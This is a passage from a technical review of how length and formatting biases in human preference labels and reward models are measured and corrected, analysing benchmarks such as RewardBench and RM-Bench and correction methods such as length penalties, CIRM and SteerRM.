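Hu and colleagues also collected human votes that show how the choice of pairs affects agreement. They used AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a language model judge compares answers with a fixed set of reference answers. Its developers did not correct for length at first because people showed similar biases, according to *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), which added a statistical correction. Hu and colleagues instead proposed AdapAlpaca, which compares each answer with a reference of similar length. GPT-4 wrote answers in three styles for them, and people judged these against both the fixed and the length-matched references.

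| Win rate of GPT-4's answers | Concise | Detailed | Quality-enhanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, original references | 10.8% | 61.6% | 66.7% |
| People, references of similar length | 29.6% | 56.0% | 58.9% |
| Judge, uncorrected, original references | 16.0% | 65.8% | 70.2% |
| Judge, corrected for length, original references | 35.2% | 54.1% | 49.4% |

Matching the lengths cut the gap between detailed and concise answers from 51 points to 26, so people still preferred the detailed ones.

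In the last two rows, a length correction made the judge agree less with human votes when the answers differed in length, and more when their lengths were similar. On the original pairs, the judge's win rates were off by an average of 4 points without the correction and 16 with it. On the length-matched pairs, they were off by 12 points without it and 6 with it. These win rates cover only three sets of answers, and the matched references may differ from the originals in more than length.

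### Labels that contain shortcuts

Other researchers think annotators often use length and formatting to avoid the work of judging content. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French dataset, warns that some users may rely on length, tone or formatting instead of reading both answers carefully. Scale AI found that users also favoured answers that took longer to load. It suspects users take the wait itself as a sign of thoroughness, although an unmeasured difference between the answers could also explain the result.

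Shortcuts are most harmful where errors are hard to see. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that preferred answers to clinical cases were systematically longer but tended to be rated lower on safety-critical qualities. In July 2026 Arena, the organisation that now runs Chatbot Arena, reported using search agents to check the factual claims in each answer across about 130,000 text comparisons. Models that people preferred were only slightly more factual. A long answer with many facts can win the vote and also introduce errors. Arena still defends the votes, arguing that clear formatting and prose are part of communicating well, and prefers to measure errors directly.

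If annotators share a bias, one can try to model it. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, give each annotator k a bias θ_k towards answers with a chosen attribute, such as being long. With r for the true reward and δ equal to 1 if an answer has the attribute and 0 if not,

P(annotator k prefers A to B) = logistic(r_A − r_B + θ_k(δ_A − δ_B)).

The method uses DPO to fit the annotators' biases together with the policy, then discards the biases. A choice changes the policy less when the annotator's bias already explains it, and more when it goes against that bias.

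Ferrara and colleagues applied this to MultiPref, which records who made each of 30,847 judgements. In pairs where one answer had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other, the longer one won about 73% of the time (log-odds of 0.99). Markdown gave almost the same advantage (log-odds of 0.98).

The labels do not determine how much of that advantage is bias. Suppose two answers are equally good apart from length, and the longer one wins with log-odds of 0.99. Any combination of reward for length and bias toward length that adds up to 0.99 predicts these votes exactly, including all reward or all bias. Ferrara and colleagues prove that, in general, if enough annotators have judged the same pairs, the votes determine how much more biased one annotator is than another, but not the average bias. They conclude that choosing a value for the average bias is a normative decision.

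In practice, their training started with the bias at zero and a policy that had not yet learned from the preferences. The bias ended at about 0.8 for a small model and 0.7 for a larger one. The rest of the 0.99 went into the reward. Ordinary DPO made the small model's answers 96 tokens longer, and the bias term removed about half of that increase.

The method worked well when the true bias was known. Ferrara and colleagues added signatures to answers and simulated annotators who favoured women's names. Ordinary DPO raised the share of signatures with women's names from 50% to 96% in the small model, but the corrected version kept it at about 55%.

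For length, they checked the result on new labels by comparing accuracy on pairs that differed in length with accuracy on pairs that did not. After ordinary DPO, the reward implied by the small model's policy was 13 points more accurate on the pairs that differed. The correction reduced this gap to between 0 and 2 points, which they take as a sign that the bias has gone. But an unbiased reward could also have such a gap. If longer answers are often better, pairs that differ in length also differ more in quality, which makes them easier to judge.

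### What a fall in agreement means

In the example above, where the answers are equally good, a reward model that favours the longer one agrees with 73% of the labels, and one that ignores length agrees with 50%. If people chose the longer answers for their information, the corrected model has lost 23 points of real accuracy, and a policy trained on its scores is rewarded less for including that information. If people used length as a shortcut for judging quality, the corrected model predicts quality as well as before, and the 23 points measure the bias in the labels.

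Even if the second view is right, a fall in agreement doesn't prove that debiasing worked, because damage to the model's other signals also lowers agreement. Matched pairs help distinguish the two causes, because lower accuracy on them is evidence of damage whichever view is right.

Both views also imply that if a reward model favours a feature more than people do, weakening its response to the human level should raise agreement with the labels. When Bharadwaj and colleagues fine-tuned their reward models against each feature, disagreement with people fell by 17 points for jargon and 23 for vagueness, both of which the models had favoured more than people did. Disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists, which the models had favoured about as much as people did. The rise for lists is a loss only if people were right to prefer them.

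## How does the make-up of a benchmark shape the answer?

A benchmark's mix of bias-aligned, bias-conflicting and matched pairs can determine whether the same correction looks harmful or helpful. Benchmark developers rarely report this mix, but readers can often infer it from how they built the pairs or from published accuracies.

### RewardBench

*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) was the first widely used benchmark for reward models. It has 2,985 prompts, each with one preferred and one rejected answer, in four sections (Chat, Chat Hard, Safety and Reasoning). Most pairs come from existing evaluation sets.

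| Subset | Pairs | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Relative length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat: AlpacaEval Easy and Hard | 195 | From a stronger model | From a weaker model | Not controlled |
| Chat: AlpacaEval Length | 95 | From Llama 2 Chat 70B | From Guanaco 13B | Similar: the models average 1,790 and 1,774 characters |
| Chat and Chat Hard: MT Bench | 105 | Higher rating | Lower rating | Not controlled |
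| Chat Hard: LLMBar Natural | 100 | Better answer | Worse answer | Not controlled |
| Chat Hard: LLMBar Adversarial | 319 | Follows the instruction | Looks good but misses the instruction | Not controlled |
| Safety: should refuse | 490 | Refusal | Harmful answer | Preferred usually shorter |
| Safety: should respond | 250 | Helpful answer | Refusal | Preferred usually longer |
| Reasoning: code | 984 | Correct code | Code with a bug | Nearly equal |
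| Reasoning: maths | 447 | Reference solution | Wrong answer from a model | Not controlled |

The adversarial items come from LLMBar, a test set designed to fool language model judges. In the largest group, the rejected answer responds to a closely related instruction instead of the one in the prompt. The reward model Starling-RM-34B was right on 91.0% of LLMBar's natural pairs but only 31.3% of this group, far below the 50% expected from guessing. Style may not be the only cause of these errors. Lambert and colleagues note that the two answers in adversarial pairs are often similar in style but slightly different in subject, so a reward model can also err by failing to detect that an answer is off topic.

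Shinoda and colleagues tested two length-only corrections on two reward models, and their results allow an estimate of how often the preferred answer in RewardBench is the longer one. A length-only correction cannot reorder two answers of equal length, so any change in total accuracy must come from pairs that differ in length. A single set of shares fits all four results, with the preferred answer longer in about 37% of pairs (aligned), shorter in about 50% (conflicting) and equally long in about 13%. A length correction therefore raises total accuracy unless it loases about 1.4 times as many points on aligned pairs as it gains on conflicting ones. In the open preference datasets in *A Long Way to Go*, by contrast, the longer answer won more often than not.

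The mix is very different for bold text. For pairs whose preferred answer has less bold text, every accuracy that Shinoda and colleagues report is either 66.67% or 100%, which suggests that there are only about three such pairs. The accuracies for pairs whose preferred answer has more bold text are consistent with about 50 pairs. Removing a bias towards bold text can therefore lower accuracy on RewardBench but can hardly raise it.

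These shares count every pair once, but the official score gives the four sections equal weight. Chat has 358 pairs and Reasoning has 1,431, so a Chat pair counts four times as much as the average Reasoning pair. FsfairX already scores 99.4% on Chat, so a correction could lower its score there substantially but raise it by at most 0.6 points.

### RewardBench 2

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) replaced pairs of answers with sets of four, one preferred and three rejected, except in its Ties domain, which has a different format. A reward model gets a four-answer item right only if it scores the preferred answer above the other three, so guessing gives 25%. About 70% of the benchmark's 1,865 prompts are previously unreleased questions that people had asked chatbots, collected through the WildChat project.

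| Domain | Prompts | Source of prompts | How the developers labelled the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Chatbot users | Two language models had to agree on whether an answer was accurate |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | Chatbot users, with an added constraint | A program checked the constraint, such as avoiding the letter "u" |
| Maths | 183 | Chatbot users | Majority vote among generated answers, then a manual check |
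| Safety | 450 | CoCoNot, a dataset on when to refuse | GPT-4o applied rubrics, then a manual check |
| Focus | 495 | Chatbot users | Rejected answers respond to a rewritten prompt |
| Ties | 102 | The developers | Manual check |

RewardBench 2's format magnifies small changes in pairwise accuracy. If a reward model has a 90% chance of beating each of the three rejected answers, independently, it gets 72.9% of items right. At 89%, it gets 70.5% right, so a one-point drop in pairwise accuracy lowers the benchmark score by 2.4 points. A drop in score on RewardBench 2 is therefore not directly comparable with one on RewardBench.

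A length bias also has more chances to cause an error when each item has four answers, as in RewardBench 2. If length were unrelated to quality, at least one rejected answer would be longer than the preferred one in three-quarters of items. The actual proportion may differ. RewardBench 2 also doesn't separate items by style, so if accuracy falls, you can't tell from its total score whether the bias helped less on items where it favored the preferred answer or whether other signals were damaged.

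The Ties domain covers questions with several equally good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. It is the only domain where the size of the differences between rewards counts. Part of the Ties score depends on whether the gap between the lowest-scored correct answer and the best wrong answer exceeds the gap between the highest- and lowest-scored correct answers. If "red" scores 3.0, "green" 2.0 and the best wrong answer 1.5, the ranking is right, but the model fails this part because the first gap is 0.5 and the second is 1.0. By removing arbitrary differences between correct answers, debiasing could improve the Ties score without changing any ranking.

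The final score is the plain average of the six domain scores, so each Ties prompt carries almost five times the weight of a prompt in Focus, which has more prompts.

### RM-Bench

Style is an explicit part of the design in Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*. They first collected a correct and an incorrect answer to each of 1,327 prompts in four domains:

- For chat (129 prompts), GPT-4o wrote a correct answer, and the researchers used a jailbreak to make it insert factual errors. Human annotators checked both versions.
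- For maths (529) and code (228), they sampled several GPT-4o answers and kept a correct and an incorrect one, using reference answers or unit tests to tell them apart.
- For safety (441), they paired refusals of harmful requests with harmful answers, and helpful answers to harmless requests with needless refusals.

GPT-4o's original answers were mostly detailed and formatted in Markdown, the markup used for headings, lists and bold text. The researchers had GPT-4o remove the formatting to make a detailed plain version, then summarise that version to make a concise one. Each answer therefore comes in three styles, which gives nine pairings per prompt.

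| | Rejected: concise | Rejected: detailed | Rejected: detailed, Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Preferred: concise** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| **Preferred: detailed** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| **Preferred: detailed, Markdown** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

One of their examples concerns Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment about quantum superposition. The reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B scored a correct one-sentence answer 4.48. It scored the same sentence 4.47 with "superposition" changed to "entanglement", which makes the answer wrong. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong answer raised its score to 4.66, above the correct answer's score.

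Each split contains three of the nine pairings, so the overall accuracy is the average of Easy, Normal and Hard. A large loss on Easy can then cancel an equally large gain on Hard, as in this invented example:

| | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward model | 90% | 70% | 45% | 68.3% |
| After correction A | 70% | 70% | 65% | 68.3% |
| After correction B | 78% | 64% | 63% | 68.3% |

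Correction A makes the model less sensitive to style without lowering its accuracy on equally styled answers. Correction B also makes the model less sensitive to style but lowers that accuracy, and the overall score is the same. Gains and losses can offset each other like this in practice. After a regression-based length correction, FsfairX lost 29 points on Easy and gained 30 on Hard, and its overall accuracy stayed at 71.3%.

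The average can also hide differences between uncorrected models. BTRM_Qwen2_7b and SOLAR-10.7B had nearly the same overall accuracy, at 64.9% and 64.8%. But BTRM_Qwen2_7b strongly favours elaborate answers, scoring 90.7% on Easy and 34.5% on Hard, while SOLAR-10.7B leans towards plain ones, scoring 57.5% on Easy and 69.4% on Hard.

When a reward model's accuracy falls on RM-Bench's Easy split, it mostly loses successes that were lucky. Every correct and every incorrect answer appears in all three styles, so style doesn't predict correctness, and a style-neutral model should do about equally well on all three splits. This argument is somewhat weaker because the concise answers are summaries. In chat, they average 40 tokens and the Markdown answers more than 400, so a summary may leave out the detail that made an answer wrong. Liu and colleagues describe checks on the original answers, before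 they were rewritten.

Normal is the cleanest test of lost quality signal, because its pairs are matched in style. But answers in the same style don't always have the same length:

| Average tokens, preferred / rejected | Concise | Detailed | Detailed, Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 40 / 40 | 351 / 406 | 423 / 489 |
| Safety | 25 / 29 | 172 / 183 | 385 / 438 |
| Maths | 319 / 321 | 500 / 504 | 720 / 720 |
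| Code | 503 / 488 | 628 / 623 | 664 / 658 |

In chat, the longer rejected answers are about 16% longer than the preferred ones, so a length penalty could raise Normal accuracy slightly and hide some loss of accuracy. Lengths match better in maths and code, but many reward models have little ability to lose there. The 20 best models in the 2024 paper had average accuracies between 49.6% and 59.4% on code, close to guessing.

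Small changes in chat accuracy also reflect only a few comparisons. The chat domain's Normal split has 387 pairs from 129 prompts, so one percentage point is about four pairs. But the official score, as Wang and colleagues explain, weights the four domains equally, so each chat prompt counts about four times as much as a maths prompt.

### Tests made only of conflicting or manipulated pairs

Some researchers test debiasing only where the bias is likely to cause errors. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces JudgeBiasBench, which covers 12 biases in four categories. The largest category, superficial quality, consists of length, citations of authority, attractive formatting, assertiveness, sycophancy, emotional tone and concrete detail. The others cover the context of the judgement, the order of the answers, and cues about gender or race.

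For each bias, the researchers sampled 500 pairs from HelpSteer3-Preference, a human-labelled dataset, and altered them to introduce the feature. They then had a strong language model check the altered pairs, and discarded those in which the change had reversed which answer was better. In their examples, the correct answer says that 0.9 is greater than 0.11, while the incorrect answer says the opposite and is made more persuasive by an invented reference, bold text or the word "undoubtedly".

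Zhou and colleagues distinguish bias from error. A judge that accepts 7 as the square root of 36 has made a mistake about content, which may not involve any preference about style. Their bias measure therefore uses only pairs that the judge got right before the manipulation. This isolates the effect of the feature, but it can also hide damage from debiasing.

Suppose a reward model gets 400 of 500 original pairs right, and the manipulation flips 100 of those, a bias rate of 25%. After debiasing, it gets 320 original pairs right, and the manipulation flips 48, a bias rate of 15%. The bias rate has improved, but the model is right less often both before the manipulation (320 pairs instead of 400) and after it (272 instead of 300). Measuring accuracy on the original pairs as well as the bias rate would show this loss.

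Arena-StyleConflict uses natural answers instead. In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) drew it from a public collection of about 140,000 Arena votes. They kept English conversations with a single prompt, no code and a clear winner. From these, they selected pairs in which the voter chose the shorter answer and the longer one was at least 1.3 times as long, with at least as much Markdown. The final set has 1,000 pairs, all bias-conflicting. Five uncorrected reward models scored between 20.3% and 50.7% on it.

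A rule that always picks the shorter answer would score 100%. A model that overcorrects by penalizing length can therefore score as well as a neutral one, and its score could keep rising as the penalty grew. In the break-even formula, the aligned share is zero, so the result leaves out the usual loss from debiasing, which occurs when the model stops choosing longer answers that people prefer. Accuracy can still fall if training damages other signals or strengthens the bias, and it did fall for one of the five models after fine-tuning.

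Selecting pairs by the vote also concentrates mistaken votes. Suppose the longer answer is truly better in 65% of pairs with such a length gap, and voters choose the worse answer 20% of the time. They will then choose the shorter answer in 41% of pairs, correctly in 28% and by mistake in 13%. Almost a third of the labels in a test made from those pairs would be wrong, so a perfect judge of quality would score only 68%, compared with 88% on the pairs where voters chose the longer answer. A low score on a conflicting-only test therefore partly results from the selection, and a model could exceed 68% by penalising length.

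Liu, Miao and colleagues evaluated their method on Arena-StyleConflict, RM-Bench's Hard split and the seven superficial-quality subsets of JudgeBiasBench. They limited the loss on ordinary held-out pairs when choosing how strong to make each correction, but none of the three reported tests measures that loss. The Arena collection could also supply a counterpart set of pairs, chosen by the same length and formatting rule, in which voters preferred the longer answer. Reporting results on both sets would show the method's gains and losses.

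### Who decides which answer is better

RM-Bench's labels for maths and code come from reference answers and unit tests. Formatting cannot make a wrong solution correct, so a reward model that stops favouring formatting does not go against any human preference in these labels. RewardBench 2 similarly uses programs to check whether responses follow precise instructions. Malik and colleagues favour such labels because they consider the preferences in vote-based benchmarks too subjective to optimise for.

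Votes also reflect people's taste in presentation. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) presents a benchmark that includes the preferences of a diverse group of people, which it lists as missing from RewardBench. Votes are also noisy because annotators disagree. Lambert and colleagues cite this disagreement as the reason for accuracy ceilings of 60% to 70% on older human-labelled test sets, so a change of a few points is large relative to the 10 to 20 points between guessing and the ceiling.

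Many labels reflect decisions by the benchmark's developers. In RewardBench's Chat section, the developers usually paired a strong model's answer with a weak model's, then verified the pairs by hand, prioritising helpfulness, factuality and honesty. Liu, Yao and colleagues object that a reward model can do well on such pairs by recognising the style of powerful models. Removing that style preference could lower the score even if the model judged content as well as before. In RewardBench 2's Focus domain, the developers labelled each answer according to the prompt that produced it, and checked this method instead of every item.

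The same correction can therefore raise accuracy on RM-Bench and lower agreement with votes, and both results can be valid. Making a reward model insensitive to Markdown helps it avoid favoring wrong answers that are well formatted, but it also removes a preference that many voters share.

### Checking a benchmark for style shortcuts

Developers of a benchmark without style splits can still test how well style alone predicts the labels. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test for 2,830 pairs that measure whether a reward model can recognise what a particular user wants. Gemini 3 Flash wrote both answers to each question. One had to satisfy a list of points that mattered to the user, and the other to avoid them. On those points, human annotators gave the preferred answers average scores of 4.84 to 4.93 out of 5 and the rejected ones 1.44 to 1.49. Both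 kinds scored at least 4.3 on factuality, relevance and helpfulness, though the preferred ones scored higher on all three.

For the style check, the researchers trained two simple classifiers to tell preferred from rejected answers. One used only the frequencies of 150 function words, such as articles and prepositions. The other used the number of tokens, the number of sentences, their average length, the variety of words and the density of punctuation. The classifiers were between 61% and 65% accurate on users whose answers had not been in the training data.

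Ma and colleagues conclude that style cannot reliably identify the preferred answer. But their classifiers' 65% accuracy is above the 50% expected from guessing, so style carries some information about the labels. The features describe single answers, and if the classifiers scored each answer separately, comparing the two answers in a pair would be more accurate. Under a simple model with normally distributed scores, 65% on single answers corresponds to about 71% on pairs. Many of the tested reward models scored between 60% and 72%, but that doesn't show that they used style, because the classifiers were trained on this benchmark's labels and the reward models were not.

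A paraphrase test addresses that question more directly. A language model reworded every answer while keeping its meaning, and the average accuracy of six reward models changed by at most 2.1 points. The models therefore did not depend much on exact wording. The test is weaker evidence about length, because the longer answer can still be longer after paraphrasing. Average accuracy could also stay stable if changes on individual pairs cancelled out.

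The reward models in these tests had no information about the user, yet the best reached about 75% accuracy. Ma and colleagues attribute this to overlap between what individual users want and what people generally value, including clear structure. Removing a reward model's preference for structured answers could therefore lower its accuracy on this benchmark, even though the benchmark is meant to measure personal preferences.

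## What happens when a finished reward model is corrected without retraining?

Developers can correct a reward model after training by adjusting its scores, changing some of its activations while it processes an answer, or editing the weights of its last layer. These corrections take little compute, and they make any loss of accuracy easier to measure because the model is otherwise unchanged. Retraining, by contrast, can change accuracy for reasons unrelated to the bias.

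### Subtracting a length term from the score

The length penalty replaces the score r(x) of an answer x with

r(x) − α|x|,

where |x| is the answer's length in characters. At the common setting of α = 0.001, an answer loses 1 point per 1,000 characters. If two answers had equal scores and one was 1,000 characters shorter, the Bradley–Terry formula would now give the shorter one a 73% chance of being preferred. The same setting can be too weak for one reward model and too strong for another, because reward models differ in how much they favour length and in how widely their scores vary.

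Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, estimate the size of the correction from the scores themselves. They assume that a score is the sum of a true reward and a bias that depends only on length. If m(ℓ) is the average score of answers of length ℓ, the corrected difference between answers x₁ and x₂ is

r(x₁) − r(x₂) − [m(|x₁|) − m(|x₂|)].

If 500-character answers score 1.2 on average and 1,500-character answers score 2.0, a 1,500-character answer beats a 500-character one after the correction only if its original score was more than 0.8 higher.

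The method estimates m at a given length from a fixed share of the scored answers, those closest in length. It fits a straight line to their scores, with more weight on the closest answers, then repeats the fit with less weight on answers whose scores lie far from the curve. Because the curve can bend, the correction per character can differ between short and long answers. A simpler version averages the scores of all answers within a fixed distance in length, but its result depends more on the choice of distance.

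The method needs no labels, but it relies on the strong assumption that the expected difference in true reward between two answers is zero whatever their lengths. If longer answers are better on average, the curve includes that difference in quality, so the correction removes it. In the Gaussian example, this kind of regression on length alone made the content-only score less accurate.

Huang and colleagues tested 33 reward models on RewardBench. For each model, they fitted the curve to its scores for all 5,970 answers in the benchmark.

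| Correction | Mean change in RewardBench score | Worst | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length penalty | +2.18 | −1.76 | +5.97 |
| Local average | +2.93 | −1.03 | +9.01 |
| Local regression | +3.11 | −1.02 | +9.22 |

Reward models that strongly favoured longer answers gained the most accuracy, and those with little length bias changed little. These gains don't prove that the correction preserved every signal of quality. The preferred answer in RewardBench is more often the shorter one, so reducing a model's preference for length can raise its accuracy there even if some signal of quality is lost.

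### The same correction on two benchmarks

Shinoda and colleagues tested the penalty and the regression on FsfairX and GRM. They also tested CIRM, their own method, which changes activations inside the reward model. The table gives accuracy in percent. For RewardBench, "longer" and "shorter" describe the preferred answer.

| | RewardBench, longer | RewardBench, shorter | RewardBench, all | RM-Bench Easy | RM-Bench Normal | RM-Bench Hard | RM-Bench overall |
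|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **FsfairX** | 95.14 | 77.93 | 86.68 | 88.43 | 75.74 | 49.82 | 71.33 |
| Length penalty | 93.45 | 85.12 | 89.67 | 82.39 | 77.11 | 59.55 | 73.02 |
| Regression | 93.45 | 85.95 | 90.08 | 59.64 | 74.13 | 80.07 | 71.28 |
| CIRM | 95.25 | 78.02 | 86.80 | 88.95 | 75.74 | 49.04 | 71.24 |
| **GRM** | 89.94 | 89.34 | 88.96 | 86.68 | 71.47 | 45.68 | 67.95 |
| Length penalty | 88.14 | 90.99 | 89.13 | 84.00 | 71.56 | 51.25 | 68.94 |
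| Regression | 90.62 | 88.35 | 88.71 | 69.52 | 70.20 | 66.96 | 68.89 |
| CIRM | 90.17 | 89.42 | 89.13 | 86.18 | 71.87 | 47.59 | 68.55 |

For FsfairX, the regression gave the best result on RewardBench, raising accuracy from 86.68% to 90.08%. On RM-Bench, a large loss on Easy and a large gain on Hard cancelled out. The break-even share of bias-aligned pairs was 83% on RewardBench but only 51% on RM-Bench. RM-Bench's answers differ subtly in content and often greatly in length, so a length correction reverses far more rankings on RM-Bench than on RewardBench.

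The regression overcorrected FsfairX on RM-Bench. The corrected model scored 20 points higher on Hard than on Easy, so it now favoured short, plain answers. One possible cause is that the curve pools answers to different prompts. If prompts that call for long answers also receive higher scores for other reasons, the curve will be steeper than the model's response to length within a prompt. GRM, by contrast, was almost equally accurate on all three splits after the regression.

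On RewardBench, however, the regression slightly increased GRM's preference for length. Accuracy rose by 0.7 points where the preferred answer was longer and fell by 1.0 point where it was shorter. This is probably because the longer answer in RewardBench is more often the rejected one. An accurate reward model will therefore give longer answers lower scores on average even if it ignores length, and the regression corrects for that pattern as if it were a bias against long answers.

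The penalty raised FsfairX's accuracy on RM-Bench's Normal pairs by 1.4 points, perhaps because the rejected answer is slightly longer in some pairs. The regression lowered Normal accuracy by 1.6 points for FsfairX and 1.3 for GRM, although this length difference might also have helped it.

### Holding neurons at their median

CIRM changes the activations of neurons in the reward model to correct for five features: length, paragraph breaks, word overlap with the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text. Shinoda and colleagues took 500 items from RewardBench and recorded every neuron's activation at the end of each answer. For each feature, they selected the k neurons whose activations correlated most positively with it and the k whose activations correlated most negatively. When the model scores a new answer, CIRM sets each selected neuron's activation to its median over the 500 items.

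With m* for these fixed values, the comparison between two answers becomes

r(x₁, m*) − r(x₂, m*).

The selected neurons now have the same values for both answers, so they cannot favour the longer or more heavily formatted one. Other neurons can still bias the score in that direction. CIRM can also remove useful information, for example if a selected neuron responds to both length and completeness.

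In the example about autumn leaves, CIRM reversed FsfairX's ranking, so the short right answer scored higher (−3.0625) than the long wrong one (−3.1250). Across RM-Bench, however, FsfairX became slightly more sensitive to style, as its Hard accuracy fell by 0.8 points and its Easy accuracy rose by 0.5. For GRM, Hard accuracy rose by 1.9 points and Easy accuracy fell by 0.5.

Neither model's total accuracy on RewardBench changed by more than 0.2 points. CIRM lowered accuracy by about 1 point on pairs where the preferred answer had fewer paragraph breaks, although it was meant to help there. Shinoda and colleagues suspect that the corrections for different features interact.

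They also suggest that FsfairX changed so little because CIRM edited only 0.085% of its neurons, compared with 1.7% of GRM's. They had chosen k for each feature by searching on the same 500 RewardBench items. If larger edits reduce accuracy on those items, such a search tends to lead to small edits.

### What the corrected scores did in DPO

Shinoda and colleagues then used each corrected reward model to label training data. They took five answers to each of about 60,000 prompts, marked the highest-scoring as chosen and the lowest-scoring as rejected, and used DPO to train two policies, one based on Llama 3 8B and one on Gemma 2 9B.

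The labels show large changes that hardly affected RewardBench accuracy. The table shows how often the chosen answer was longer than the rejected one.

| | No correction | Length penalty | Regression | CIRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 63.2% | 41.1% | 41.7% | 63.4% |
| GRM | 54.9% | 25.7% | 52.7% | 51.7% |

The penalty changed GRM's total RewardBench accuracy by only 0.2 points, but here it made the shorter answer the chosen one in about three-quarters of pairs. The five answers to a prompt came from the same language model and were probably close in quality, so a fixed deduction for length could often decide the ranking. Many RewardBench pairs differ more in quality, and the deduction rarely outweighs those differences.

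A language model judge compared the trained policies' answers with GPT-4 Turbo's on AlpacaEval 2.0. Each cell below gives the change in the length-controlled win rate, which adjusts for the judge's preference for longer answers, followed by the change in the ordinary win rate. Both changes are relative to the policy trained with the uncorrected reward model.

| Reward model, policy | Length penalty | Regression | CIRM |
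|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX, Llama 3 | +6.3 / −2.9 | +5.3 / −2.7 | +1.7 / +1.5 |
| GRM, Llama 3 | +7.0 / −7.3 | +2.2 / +0.1 | +4.4 / +2.7 |
| FsfairX, Gemma 2 | +5.6 / −4.0 | +5.3 / −7.2 | +2.4 / +2.0 |
| GRM, Gemma 2 | +2.8 / −7.2 | +1.2 / −1.7 | +0.4 / −0.6 |

Shinoda and colleagues conclude that CIRM avoids the trade-off of the two length corrections. It raised the length-controlled win rate in all four cases and the ordinary win rate in three. Scores on MT-Bench, where a judge rates answers from 1 to 10, rose by 0.08 in two cases and fell by 0.02 and 0.12 in the others. The falls in ordinary win rate under the length penalty are hard to interpret, because a judge that favours long answers will mark down a policy for writing shorter ones. But the penalty overshot in at least one respect, since Gemma's answers on AlpacaEval averaged 1,400 characters after DPO with GRM's penalised scores,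 compared with 1,507 before any DPO.

CIRM's gains with FsfairX are also unlikely to come from less length bias, because the longer answer was chosen about as often as before. Some of the gains may be variation between training runs. When Shinoda and colleagues left out the correction for exclamation marks, which involved only 100 of FsfairX's 2.2 million neurons, the Llama policy's length-controlled win rate fell by 2.4 points, more than the 1.7 points the whole method had gained.

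### Zeroing features that respond to formatting

A single neuron can respond to several properties of an answer. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) try to separate these properties with a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to express a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. They apply ready-made autoencoders for Llama 3.1 8B, with 131,072 features per layer, to six reward models built from that language model.

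To find the features that respond to Markdown, they had GPT-4.1 mini write 500 answers with formatting and then remove only the markup. For each feature j, they averaged its activation over the tokens of each version and took the difference. With μ_j for the mean of this difference over the 500 pairs and σ_j for its spread, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the feature's rank depends on

score_j = μ_j / (σ_j + ε),

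where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A high score means that formatting raises the feature's activation strongly and consistently. SteerRM sets the ten highest-scoring features to zero, converts the remaining ones back into activations, and lets the reward model continue from there.

Most of the top 100 candidates were in the early layers, as were most of CIRM's neurons, which makes sense for properties as visible as bold markers and line breaks. One of the selected features responds to the double asterisks that mark bold text. But another responds to software documentation as well as to headers and code blocks, so removing it could also affect how the model judges content.

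Sun and colleagues report these accuracies on RM-Bench, before and after the correction:

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 88.9 → 83.9 | 74.9 → 74.1 | 47.3 → 56.5 | 70.3 → 71.5 |
| QRM | 87.8 → 81.1 | 73.4 → 71.2 | 47.5 → 54.9 | 69.5 → 69.1 |
| URM | 83.9 → 78.3 | 73.7 → 73.0 | 53.7 → 61.0 | 70.5 → 70.8 |
| Base-RM | 85.5 → 81.3 | 73.3 → 71.8 | 51.0 → 54.4 | 69.9 → 69.2 |
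| Ins-RM | 90.7 → 87.1 | 75.8 → 75.1 | 43.8 → 50.1 | 70.1 → 70.8 |
| Tulu | 91.9 → 86.4 | 73.8 → 73.6 | 33.9 → 44.2 | 66.5 → 68.1 |
| Mean change | −5.1 | −1.0 | +7.3 | +0.4 |

Normal accuracy fell in all six models, by between 0.2 and 2.2 points and by an average of 1 point. The researchers describe it as largely stable, and the average loss is small, but a fall in every model suggests slight damage to the models' judgement of content. The six results are not independent, because the models share an architecture and a test set. In a separate test on a reward model based on Gemma 2, Normal accuracy fell by only 0.1 points, while Hard accuracy rose by 5.7 and Easy accuracy fell by 4.3.

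Some of the lost accuracy may come from the autoencoder's reconstruction errors rather than from zeroing features. In the layers that Sun and colleagues considered, reconstructing a single layer's activations without removing any features changed rewards by about 0.65 to 1.14 points. Measuring accuracy after reconstruction alone would separate the two causes.

The choice of features also mattered. When Sun and colleagues used only 50 pairs to find the features, just three of the ten matched the usual selection. Skywork's score then fell 4.6 points on Normal and rose only 0.8 on Hard. With features found from 500 of RM-Bench's own pairs, its score fell 0.5 points on Normal and rose 13.2 on Hard. That selection used no preference labels, but it used answers from the test set.

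### Subtracting a raw difference and borrowing features

Sun and colleagues compared SteerRM with a simpler method, which subtracts the average difference in activations between formatted and plain versions from the activations of every answer at each target layer. With this method, overall accuracy fell to between 47.6% and 59.5%, close to guessing. Skywork's accuracy was 20.8% on Easy and 81.5% on Hard, so the subtraction reversed its preference for formatting. Skywork also lost 21 points on Normal.

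They conclude that debiasing requires separating activations into sparse features. The experiment is too narrow to support this. The subtraction applied the same full shift to every answer, including those with no formatting to remove. Scaling the shift down, or removing only the part of each activation that lies along the formatting direction, might have done less damage. Fein and colleagues correct some biases with linear probes, which need no sparse autoencoder.

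Using another model's features was also risky. Sun and colleagues took the ten features they had found in Skywork and set them to zero in the other five models:

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QRM | 87.8 → 75.9 | 73.4 → 70.0 | 47.5 → 56.1 | 69.5 → 67.3 |
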